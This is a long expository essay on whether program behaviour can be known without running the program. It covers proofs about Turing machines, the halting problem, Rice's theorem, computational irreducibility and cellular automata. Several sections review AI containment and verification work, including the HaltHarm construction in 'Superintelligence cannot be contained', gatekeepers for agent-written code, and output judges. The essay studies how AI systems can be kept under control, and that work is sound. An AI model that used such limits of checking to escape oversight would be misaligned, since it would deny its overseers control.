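# Is running a system the only way to know what it will do? Observation, proof and the limits of formal verification for AI

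## What does it mean to know what a program will do?

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out, one after another, on some input. Although this list is, in a sense, the whole program, programs routinely surprise the people who wrote them. Software engineers mainly use testing and formal verification to catch these surprises early. In testing, they run the program on some inputs and check the results. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a model of the program meets a precise statement of what it should do, on every input that the statement covers.

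Some writers doubt that either method can reveal much about a complicated program, and conclude that one can only run it and watch. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, for example, argues in his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that in many cases "nothing short of explicitly running a computation will determine what will happen". If that is true of advanced AI systems, nobody can know that such a system is safe before it has acted. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what one wants to know and on what counts as running.

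### Runs, properties and specifications

The state of a computation at any moment is the contents of the memory and the place the computer has reached in the instructions. A run is one execution of the program on one input, which we can write as the sequence of states from start to finish. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a paper on how to state security requirements exactly, treats a system as the set of its possible runs.

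A property is a statement about behaviour that is true or false of a system. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a ban on sending anything over the network once the system has read a file. A run breaks the ban if it contains a network write at any point after a file read. The system has the property if none of its runs break the ban.

A specification is a precise statement of the property that a system is supposed to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that when a system and its specification disagree, we correct the system, whereas we would correct a description that didn't match the system. Without a specification there are no bugs, since a program's behavior always matches its own code. A specification can also be a prohibition, such as one against running forever. Wolfram shows a tiny program that seems to compute its outputs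 without trouble until it gets the input 42, when it starts using more and more memory and never stops.

AI systems are unusual programs. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The code for this is short, and networks of the same design behave differently almost entirely because of their weights. A large network has billions of weights, which nobody writes by hand. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs on example data are good. A language model is a neural network trained on text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A few lines of ordinary code then draw one at random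 according to those probabilities, add it to the text and start again. The same question can therefore lead to different answers on different runs. But if the random draws count as part of the input, a language model is in principle a program like any other, with one run for each input.

### Two machines that add one

Wolfram works with far smaller programs than these, with the advantage that one can follow every step. They are Turing machines, a bare model of a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1936. *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* (Lederer, 2026) describes the parts: a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol; a head over one square; and a control unit, which is always in one of a few control states. At every step the head reads the symbol under it. The whole program is a fixed table that determines, from that symbol and the current control state,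 which symbol the head writes in its place, whether the head moves one square left or right, and which control state comes next.

Suppose the tape holds a number *n* in binary, and the head starts on the last digit. The machine stops when the head first moves to the right of where it started, and the digits left on the tape are the output. Wolfram used this set-up in *A New Kind of Science* to look for machines that add 1. Adding 1 in binary turns any ones at the right-hand end into zeros and the 0 before them into a 1, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). Wolfram found that exactly 17 of the 4,096 possible machines with two control states and two symbols do this. Here is the table for one of them, number 453 in his list, from *TuringMachine* in the Wolfram Language Paclet Repository.

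| Control state | Head reads | Head writes | Head moves | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | left | A |
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | left | A |

The head starts in state A on the last digit of 1011. It moves left, changing two ones to zeros and then the 0 to a 1, and then moves right over the new zeros and off the end of the number. The last row is not used here, because the head meets only zeros in state B. The machine gives the right answer for 1, 2, 3 and however many more numbers one tries.

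Machine 118050142, which has four control states, returns *n* + 1 for every input *n* up to 62, but for 63 it returns 72.

Its table explains the failure, and anyone can recover that table from the machine's number using Wolfram's numbering formula and follow it by hand. The machine carries just as machine 453 does, but on the way back its control state changes with each zero the head crosses. On the third zero the head turns round, writes ones back to the digit it had carried into, and then moves right again, clearing the ones it wrote. With three, four or five zeros to cross, it clears them all, and the output shows no sign of the detour. With six zeros the head makes a second, longer detour, which leaves a stray 1 in the square worth 8. The smallest number whose binary form ends in six ones is 63, and the same surplus of 8 appears for every number whose binary form ends in 0111111, which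 is one number in 128.

A tester who had tried every input of up to five binary digits would have passed this machine. Wolfram reports that more than 9 million of the roughly 4 billion machines with four control states compute *n* + 1 for every *n*, and that machines which match *n* + 1 for as long as this one before failing are very rare. With two, three and four control states, the machines that last longest before failing first go wrong at 3, 15 and 63 respectively.

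Lederer, a retired lecturer in computer science, tried one of his examination machines on every input up to a certain length and found no errors. He came to "believe" in it, partly because he knew how it worked and saw no reason for it to behave differently on longer inputs. But he wanted to "know", so he proved it correct with Dafny, a program verifier. His belief turned out to be true, though the evidence he had before the proof was of the same sort that machine 118050142 supplies up to 62.

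For machine 453 there is a proof short enough to give in words. It works by mathematical induction, which means showing that a claim is true in the smallest case and that, if it is true in any one case, it is true in the next. A number's tail is the run of ones at its right-hand end. Suppose the head is in control state A on the last square of a tail of *m* ones, with a 0 just before the tail. The claim is that the machine will turn the 0 into a 1 and the *m* ones into zeros, and that the head will then step off the right-hand end of the tail in control state B.

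If *m* is zero, there are no ones, so the head starts on the 0. By the second row of the table, it writes a 1 and steps right in B, as claimed. Now suppose the claim is true for tails of some length *m*, and take a tail one longer. By the first row, the head turns the last 1 into a 0 and moves left, still in A. It is now on the last square of a tail of *m* ones, so by assumption the machine does the carrying and the head returns in B to the 0 it wrote first. By the third row, it steps right over that 0 and off the end. The claim is therefore true for tails of every length. Every number ends in a tail of zero or more ones with a 0 before it, if we count the blank squares to the left as zeros. Adding 1 means changing that 0 to a 1 and the ones after it to 0s, which is what the machine does, so it computes *n* + 1 for all *n*.

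Wolfram used software to find a proof of this kind from the machine's rules. *FindInductiveProof*, a tool for such proofs in the Wolfram Language Paclet Repository, reports success only when it has proved both the smallest case and the step from each case to the next.

He is less impressed by the result than one might expect, because he thinks proof has no fundamental advantage over running the machine. Either may take an unlimited amount of work. If the machine is faulty, the search for a proof of correctness never ends, because no such proof exists. This is a fair point about searching when one does not yet know the answer, but a completed proof still establishes more than a series of test runs. Sixty-two correct outputs did not show whether the sixty-third would be correct, whereas the two-paragraph induction covers infinitely many inputs, including numbers too long for any computer to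 store.

Such a proof still rests on assumptions. Lederer notes that his proof depends on Dafny being correct. He also concedes that he never proved that his formal specification of correctly nested parentheses is equivalent to the grammar that defines them.

### One run, all runs, and how often

We can ask different kinds of questions about the two machines. "What does machine 118050142 return for 63?" is about one run, "Does machine 453 always return *n* + 1?" is about all runs, and "How often does machine 118050142 go wrong?" is about frequency. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

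| Method | A claim about one run | A claim about all runs | A claim about how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the system once | Settles it | One failure refutes it; one success proves little | Says very little |
| Testing on many inputs | Settles it for the inputs tried | One failure refutes it; successes prove it only if they exhaust the inputs | Supports an estimate, if the inputs are a fair sample |
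| Running a copy | As good as running the original on the same input | The same as testing | The same as testing |
| Proof | Settles it without a run | Can establish it | Can establish an exact rate or a limit |
| Estimation from the rules or weights | Gives a best guess | Cannot establish it | Supports an estimate without sampled runs |

Wolfram Cloud's *Proving Turing Machines Compute Successor*, a notebook on the same family of machines, includes claims about one run and about all runs. One entry states that machine 445, another of the 17, turns 7 into 8 within 20 steps. Another states that for every *n* from 1 upwards, the machine eventually halts with *n* + 1 on its tape. The proof checker Lean accepts both, but only the first could have been established by running the machine.

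Claims about frequency are easy to mistake for claims about all runs. Clarkson and Schneider compare a requirement that the average response time within each run stay below one second with a requirement that the average over all runs do so. A single very slow run can violate the first requirement without violating the second. No single run can show whether a system meets the second requirement, because that depends on the other runs and on how much each one counts. Similarly, the claim that a language model gives dangerous advice less than once in a million conversations has no definite meaning until someone specifies which conversations are counted.

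A tester could estimate how often machine 118050142 makes errors by feeding it a thousand long numbers drawn at random and counting the wrong answers. About eight of the thousand should end in 0111111 and come out 8 too high. The tester could also derive the figure of one in 128 from the table of rules, as above, without sampling. With four control states, the derivation takes a few minutes and the result is exact. For a network with billions of weights, no derivation is that easy, and an estimate computed from the weights may be the best available.

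### Running a copy and deploying the system

Running a program to see what it does is different from releasing it, because a program, unlike a bridge, can be copied exactly and almost effortlessly. Given the same input and the same random draws, a copy on a sealed-off computer goes through the same steps as the original would. A Turing machine can even be run by hand. Anyone with a pencil and the table can find out that 63 leads to 72 without any important calculation going wrong.

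The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a classification that separates trial experiments, which examine isolated capabilities under set starting conditions, from field experiments, which take place in the real environment. The distinction hardly matters for Machine 453, which gets all its input at the start. But a deployed AI agent that sends e-mails and edits files gets most of its input as it runs, and its input at the tenth step depends on how people and other programs reacted to the ninth. Testing a copy of the agent requires a stand-in for those people and programs. The test shows what the agent does with the stand-in, which may differ from what it would do in deployment.

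### Three claims that people run together

The opinion that one can only run a program and watch usually rests on some mixture of three claims.

One claim is that no general method decides what programs do. This is undecidability: for certain questions, such as whether a program will ever stop, no single algorithm gives the correct answer in finite time for every program. Undecidability does not rule out a proof about a particular program, and such a proof exists for machine 453.

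Another claim is that some programs cannot be predicted faster than they run. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that no method can find a process's later state with substantially less work than carrying out its steps. The issue here is how much computation an answer takes. Wolfram says that a finite computation can always answer a finite question, although it is sometimes too long to be practical. That computation can be done by running a copy of the program.

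The boldest claim is that observation is the only source of knowledge about a system. This claim is about evidence, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two without further argument. It is false if it covers every program and every property, because the induction for machine 453 gives us knowledge about runs that nobody has observed. It is much harder to dismiss if it covers only systems as complicated as a trained neural network. Wolfram comes close to an even stronger view. He compares trained networks to trained wild animals, and does not think that with them "one can expect to be sure of anything", however long one has watched.

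## What does the halting problem rule out?

The induction for machine 453 took some thought, so it would be useful to have a computer do that work instead. An ideal tool would read any program and always report correctly whether it has a given property. Alan Turing showed that no such tool can exist even for the simple question of whether a program will ever stop. This undecidable question is called the halting problem.

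### The program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have written a halting checker. It takes the text of a program and an input for that program, always finishes, and outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can be used as input to another program, or even to itself. We can therefore use the checker to build a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker on that program with its own text as input. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

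Contrary can be run on its own text. If the checker outputs "stops" for this case, Contrary loops forever, and if the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so every halting checker that always finishes is wrong about at least one program.

Suppose a crude checker runs a program for a million steps and outputs "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped by then. Given its own text, Contrary starts by calling this checker on itself. The checker runs a copy of Contrary, which makes its own call to the checker, and the million steps run out before that call finishes. The checker therefore outputs "runs forever", and Contrary stops. This reasoning shows that Contrary stops without anyone having to run it. A checker that ran the program for long enough would get the right answer here, but it would be wrong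 about the version of Contrary built from it.

### Running does not get round the limit

Anyone who runs a program that stops will see it stop if they wait long enough. Computer scientists call stopping a confirmable property, because some procedure eventually confirms it for every program that has it and never for one that lacks it. Running forever is not confirmable. If it were, one could alternate between steps of the program and steps of the confirming procedure until one of them finished. One always would, so together they would make a halting checker, which cannot exist.

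The limit therefore applies to watching as much as to analysis. Watching a program run for a year without stopping shows only that it doesn't stop within a year. If the program's only instruction is to go back to the beginning, reading it is enough to show that it never stops, which no amount of watching could establish. So the halting problem is an odd reason to run programs instead of reasoning about them.

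### Rice's theorem and the order of its parts

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. His theorem covers properties that depend on a program's behaviour and not on how somebody wrote it. It requires only that some programs have the property and some lack it. The order of the statement matters:

- for every such property,
- and for every checker that is supposed to decide it,
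- there is some program on which the checker fails, by giving a wrong answer or none.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a halting checker. For example, the property might be that a program prints the word "cat" at some point. For any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the original on that input with its output hidden, then prints "cat". The new program prints "cat" exactly when the original halts, so a perfect "cat" checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For other properties, the proof replaces printing "cat" with behaviour that determines whether the new program has the property.

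People often take the theorem to mean that the only way to find out what most programs will do is to run them step by step. Some also equate this with computational irreducibility. One essayist on AI who had written this removed Rice's theorem from his essay after a specialist in programming languages objected.

The objection is mainly about the order of choices in the theorem. The checker is fixed first, then a program is constructed to defeat it, and a different checker may handle that program without trouble. The theorem proves that every checker has such a program, but not whether these programs are common or rare. It also concerns what programs ever do, with no time limit. Whether a program deletes a certain file within its first billion steps is decidable, since one can run a copy for a billion steps and look. Questions about what a system will do this year are bounded in the same way.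 Answering them may take a lot of computation, but not because they are undecidable.

A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable. The answer to "Does this program ever stop?" is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if we don't know which. An infinite family of questions is undecidable when no single method answers all of them correctly. This distinction is easy to overlook. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents Gödel's and Turing's theorems as a proof that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in an "undecidable and irreducible" way. Irreducibility needs a separate argument, because Turing's theorem doesn't establish how much work any one prediction takes.

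A single program can give rise to an undecidable family of questions if it is universal, meaning that it can run any other program given to it as input. The question of which inputs make it stop includes the whole halting problem.

### From stopping to harming

The best-known application of the halting problem to AI relies on universal programs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that nobody can guarantee that a machine far more intelligent than people will stay contained. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021, and the press covered it widely.

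Their proof works the same way as the one about "cat". They imagine a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program until it stops and then carries out a routine that harms humans. The inner program cannot hurt anyone itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when the inner program stops, so a procedure that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would solve the halting problem.

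So far, the argument only applies Rice's theorem to harmful behavior. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to act as a universal program, that its input (the state of the world) can contain any program, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They set aside formal verification because, they argue, it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the whole world as its input.

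*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, because Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, whatever language it is written in. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER responds to the assumption about universality by saying that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because they have this ability.

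I think the reply is right about the theorem, but its suggestion about design seems less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use "contain" in a stricter sense than usual. They count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A guard who keeps the machine switched off prevents all harm but fails this test. The proof shows that no guard can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether to stop it or let it act.

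### What watching can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts with an agent that writes programs and submits them for execution. A gatekeeper decides which programs may run. It can read the code and run it for as long as necessary, but must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements: the program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe; its published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos it received; and it must eventually answer every request.

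| Requirement | Can some method confirm every violation? | Can some method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by running the program until it does | No |
| Publish the same report for both secrets | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The top row follows from considering a program that runs another program and then opens the safe. If the inner program stops, a long enough run will show the violation. If it never stops, the safe stays shut, but a method that could confirm this in every such case could also confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. The halting problem rules out such a method.

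It is harder to check whether a program keeps a secret. Suppose a program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs another program and publishes "0" only when that program finishes. If the other program never finishes, the report is "0" for one secret and blank for the other, which gives the secret away. But an observer looking at a blank report can't tell whether it will stay blank or the program is still about to publish. Some leaks show up quickly, for instance when the two reports differ in their first word, but no method catches them all. Confirming that a program keeps its secret is no easier, because a program that publishes its secret after another program finishes keeps it only if the other program runs forever. These results assume an observer who sees what the program publishes, but not when it publishes or whether it has stopped.

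If a program must eventually answer every request, waiting never proves a violation, because a missing answer may still come. Answers to the first thousand requests also don't prove that the next will get one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that handles request number *n* by running another program for *n* steps. The first program hangs if the second has stopped by then and answers otherwise, so it answers every request only if the second never stops.

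He proves a general rule behind the table. A requirement about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some finite record of events can establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. He therefore advises people who write rules to require the program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, rather than to never do something.

### A short program that nobody can clear

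It is easy to write a program whose safety is an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle uses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program goes through these even numbers in order and looks for two primes that add up to each one. If there are none, it opens the safe.

The program starts with 4 and finds 2 + 2. It then finds 3 + 3 for 6, 3 + 5 for 8 and 3 + 7 for 10. Each check is finite. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test that anyone is likely to run will show the program doing anything wrong. But the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved that.

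If the conjecture is false, running the program will eventually show that it is unsafe, although this may take longer than anyone can wait. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but no run can show this, whereas a proof of the conjecture would.

Programs whose behavior depends on a famous conjecture may be unusual. Pérez-Acle found in simulations that randomly generated programs seldom cause this kind of trouble, and describes the obstacle as adversarial rather than typical. A sensible gatekeeper can also refuse to run a program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, without having to solve the conjecture.

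### Checkers that turn safe programs away

A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it approves every program that has it. Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs. The usual solution is to let the checker reject some programs that have the property, which makes it easy to build one that is sound and always finishes.

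According to Pérez-Acle, such a checker needs a list of programs to admit and a procedure that always determines whether a program is on it. The list must include every program that people depend on and no forbidden ones. It may include or omit any other harmless program. A very modest list would contain only programs that load a number and return it. Anyone can recognise these from their text, and none of them can open a safe.

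The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, routinely uses a checker of this sort. The kernel accepts small extension programs through a mechanism called eBPF, whose verifier Pérez-Acle cites as an example of an admissible list. The verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. A programmer whose safe extension is rejected has to rewrite it in a form the verifier can prove safe.

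Proof-carrying code moves the work of finding a proof to the author, who must supply a proof of safety along with the program. The gatekeeper only checks the proof step by step, which is routine. This partly answers Wolfram's complaint that a search for a proof may never end, because the gatekeeper doesn't have to search. If the author fails to find a proof, the program doesn't run, so this method too excludes some safe programs.

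How high the price is depends on the list. In a clause of his results on tiny machines, Pérez-Acle reports that

 the crudest list for the rule about the safe, which admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in them, let in 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Better lists admit more, but no sound list admits everything. Against any sound checker one can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of itself and opens the safe if it finds it. A sound checker can never approve this program. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the checker has left out a safe program about as long as the checker itself.

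Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*). They agree that no procedure can decide for every possible AI whether its outputs will always be acceptable. But an ordinary neural network always stops, because it is a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic. If its inputs are *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* of them, and one could in principle run the network on each and have a judge program accept or reject the output. That makes the question decidable, but checking every input is impossible in practice, since even a 300-bit input, less than forty characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

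Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building the guarantee into the system. One way is to start with a few components proven to have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This yields an infinite list of systems that all have the property. Another way is to have the judge check each output before the system returns it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a harmless stock answer that the judge is sure to accept. The system can then never return an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network inside it does. This proof is valid and easy, but all the difficulty has moved into defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues say is the main problem.

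### Stronger claims about advanced AI

A real computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, so a program that receives no new input and hasn't stopped after 2^*m* steps must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. Halting is therefore decidable for a fixed model on a fixed machine, although Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right may need about 2^*m* steps. Strict undecidability requires something unlimited, such as memory or the range of systems to judge. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 draw larger conclusions about AI from the same theorems, and it helps to identify the unlimited element in each.

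*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under narrow definitions of these words, no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe in this sense. It is an "AGI" if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

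Their proof uses a program similar to Contrary. The program calls the AI system on the program's own text. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A system that never makes a false claim cannot answer "always stops", because giving that answer would make it false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. Humans can therefore solve a problem that the system cannot.

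This argument does apply to a fixed, finite model. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version with a time limit, in which the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly as long as the limit. But the conclusion is much weaker than the title suggests. Present language models make false claims, so they fail the first condition and the theorem doesn't restrict them. A system that solved every problem in mathematics except this puzzle about itself would not count as an AGI. The human's advantage also depends entirely on trust, since someone who doubts that the system is always right has no proof that the program stops.

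In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the 2026 conference version of their preprint, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. They also extended the result to systems that check whether other programs enter "harmful" states, though it still limits the system's judgement of other programs, not its own conduct. They acknowledge that their results are about worst cases, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

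Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, an unreviewed preprint from June. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI infallibly, completely and with a manageable amount of work. The unlimited element here is in his definition of a general AI, as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction.

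He argues, against Melo and colleagues, that limiting the question to finite systems doesn't remove the difficulty. One finite system can be checked, but a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of infinitely many others, and by a theorem of the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, there is no general method for confirming that a statement holds in all finite structures. He also adapts Rice's theorem to systems that change. For certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the next modification will preserve its safety.

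This second argument doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed after training. For such a model, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that certification is decidable by exhaustive search, though the work may be unmanageable in the worst case. Even for systems that do rewrite themselves, his result rules out only a method that gives the right answer about every proposed change. Developers could instead allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. He discusses this option and notes that the system must then wait for each check and give up safe improvements whose proofs are too hard. Those limits are serious for a developer in a hurry, but they don't make safety unverifiable, and programmers who write kernel extensions already work under them.

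*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, is a position paper, although its title suggests a further impossibility theorem. Much of its case is unrelated to computation. Großmann argues that people disagree about what AI systems should do and change their values over time, and that well-behaved systems may still do damage together. On verification, he collects results by others. One is that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that the work required by every known method grows explosively with network size in the worst case. Another is that the corresponding question is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation.

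Großmann says these results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. They count against a general procedure for certifying alignment under open-ended conditions. For a fixed, finite network, they don't establish undecidability, since an algorithm can solve any NP-complete problem. They describe how the work of verification grows across a family of networks, so they leave open how much work it would take to check a particular property of a particular network.

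## Can every program be predicted faster than it runs?

You can answer any question about what a program does within a time limit by running a copy, but if the run takes a year, a faster method would be useful. Wolfram believes there usually isn't one, except for programs whose behaviour is obviously simple. He originally called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to carry out all *n* steps.

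### A shortcut for Rule 90, and none for Rule 30

His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), which all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes. Each rule is named after the number you get by reading its list in binary.

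| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next colour under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next colour under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose row 0 has a single black cell, and we write each new row below the last. The pattern can spread by one cell on each side per step, so row *n* has up to 2*n* + 1 cells to compute. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that working down to row *n* therefore takes about *n*² cell updates, which is a trillion for row one million.

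Under Rule 90 there is a much faster way. A cell in row *n* is black if the number of routes to it from the black cell at the top is odd, and white if it is even. Each step of a route goes down one row and one cell to the left or right, so the number of routes to a cell is the sum of the numbers for its two upper neighbours. This sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other even, just as Rule 90 makes a cell black exactly when one of its upper neighbours is black and the other white.

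A route with *j* steps to the right and *n* − *j* to the left ends 2*j* − *n* cells to the right of the centre. The number of such routes is the number of ways to choose *j* things out of *n*, called a binomial coefficient. For *n* = 6, the coefficients are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1. The odd ones are at *j* = 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the only black cells in row 6 are two and six places to either side of the centre, which gives 1000100010001.

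The coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *j* has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of *n*, so there is no need to calculate it. For example, when *n* is six (110 in binary), the coefficient is odd for *j* = 2 (010) and even for *j* = 3 (011). For a cell in row one million, this means comparing 20 pairs of digits instead of making billions of cell updates.

Rule 30 looks just as simple. A cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. The first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and further down the pattern looks random over much of its width. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reports that there is no known shortcut for finding the colour of any chosen cell.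 Nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible.

### What "the same path" means

Proving that a process has no shortcut requires a definition of a shortcut, and Wolfram's is easy to get round. Take a program that computes Rule 30 but stores the first cell of every row in the wrong colour. It allows for the error when it computes the next row, and corrects it only in the row that the user asked for. It therefore reaches row *n* without ever storing the correct row *n* − 1. If irreducibility requires every program to go through exactly the automaton's states, Rule 30 isn't irreducible, even though this program saves no work.

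Zwirn and Delahaye therefore ask only that every program follow approximately the same path. They consider programs that work for every *n*, since a program for a single row could just print it. They also compare how the work grows with *n* and ignore constant factors, so a computer ten times as fast doesn't count as a shortcut.

Let *f*(*n*) be the state after *n* steps. The standard of comparison is the fastest program that writes out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). If this takes time *T*(*n*), the average time per state is *T*(*n*)/*n*. Another program follows approximately the same path if

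- it produces, in order, some data *r*(1), *r*(2), and so on up to *r*(*n*),
- a single fixed conversion program can turn each *r*(*i*) into *f*(*i*),
- and the time for converting *r*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n* as *n* grows.

The function *f* is irreducible if every program that computes it for all *n* follows approximately the same path.

The program with the wrong first cells is no longer a problem, because correcting one cell takes almost no time compared with computing a row. But if a program stores every row with its colours reversed, reversing them back takes about as long as computing another row, so by the 2011 definition the program follows a different path. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives a looser definition, in which the conversion may take as long as an average step, up to a constant factor. Under this definition, the program with reversed colours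 follows the same path.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove from their definition that an irreducible function has no faster program. Any program that computes the function follows approximately the same path as the programs that set the standard *T*(*n*), which write out *f*(1), *f*(2) and the rest. We can therefore add the conversion at every stage, so that it writes out these values too. The resulting program is of the same kind as those that set the standard, so it can't beat *T*(*n*). Since the conversions add only negligible time, the original program can't beat it either.

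The converse doesn't hold, because a computation may be slow without going through each intermediate value in turn. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, uses the example of the factorial *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Computing it seems to take about *n* multiplications, but they can be done in any order. One can find 6! as 30 × 12 × 2 = 720 without computing 4! = 24 or 5! = 120. Powers of 3 need fewer steps, since four squarings turn 3 into 3¹⁶.

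This gives irreducibility an exact meaning, but it doesn't show that anything is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the *n*th prime number as candidates, and twelve years later Zwirn wrote that proving irreducible functions exist was still out of reach. The claim that certain programs are irreducible is a plausible conjecture, though people sometimes describe it as known.

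### What is proved about Rule 110

*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110 as a cellular automaton in which a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Cook had already proved that it is universal, since a suitable starting row can encode any Turing machine and its tape.

Cook's construction seemed to require exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulates. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that a polynomial number is enough, which means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the machine's running time. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) puts the number of steps needed to simulate *t* Turing machine steps at roughly *t*³ log *t*. Neary and Woods concluded from the polynomial bound that predicting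 *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting Rule 110 is in P because simulating *t* steps from a starting row of moderate length takes only about *t*² cell updates. It is P-complete because every other problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110 with little computation. Suppose a polynomial number of processors working in parallel could predict *t* steps in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of *t*. They could then solve every problem in P about that quickly, so P would equal NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve this way. Most specialists think P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it.

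If the assumption is right, Rule 110 has no dramatic shortcut of this sort. It may still have a modest one, such as a method that needs *t*^1.5 updates instead of *t*². The result also concerns starting rows in general, so a formula for the pattern below a single black cell, like the one for Rule 90, wouldn't contradict it.

### A checker that is always right can't always be fast

Adding a time limit to Turing's argument proves a limit on speed without any such assumption. The result is the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps for inputs of length *n*, but no program solves them in about *n*² steps.

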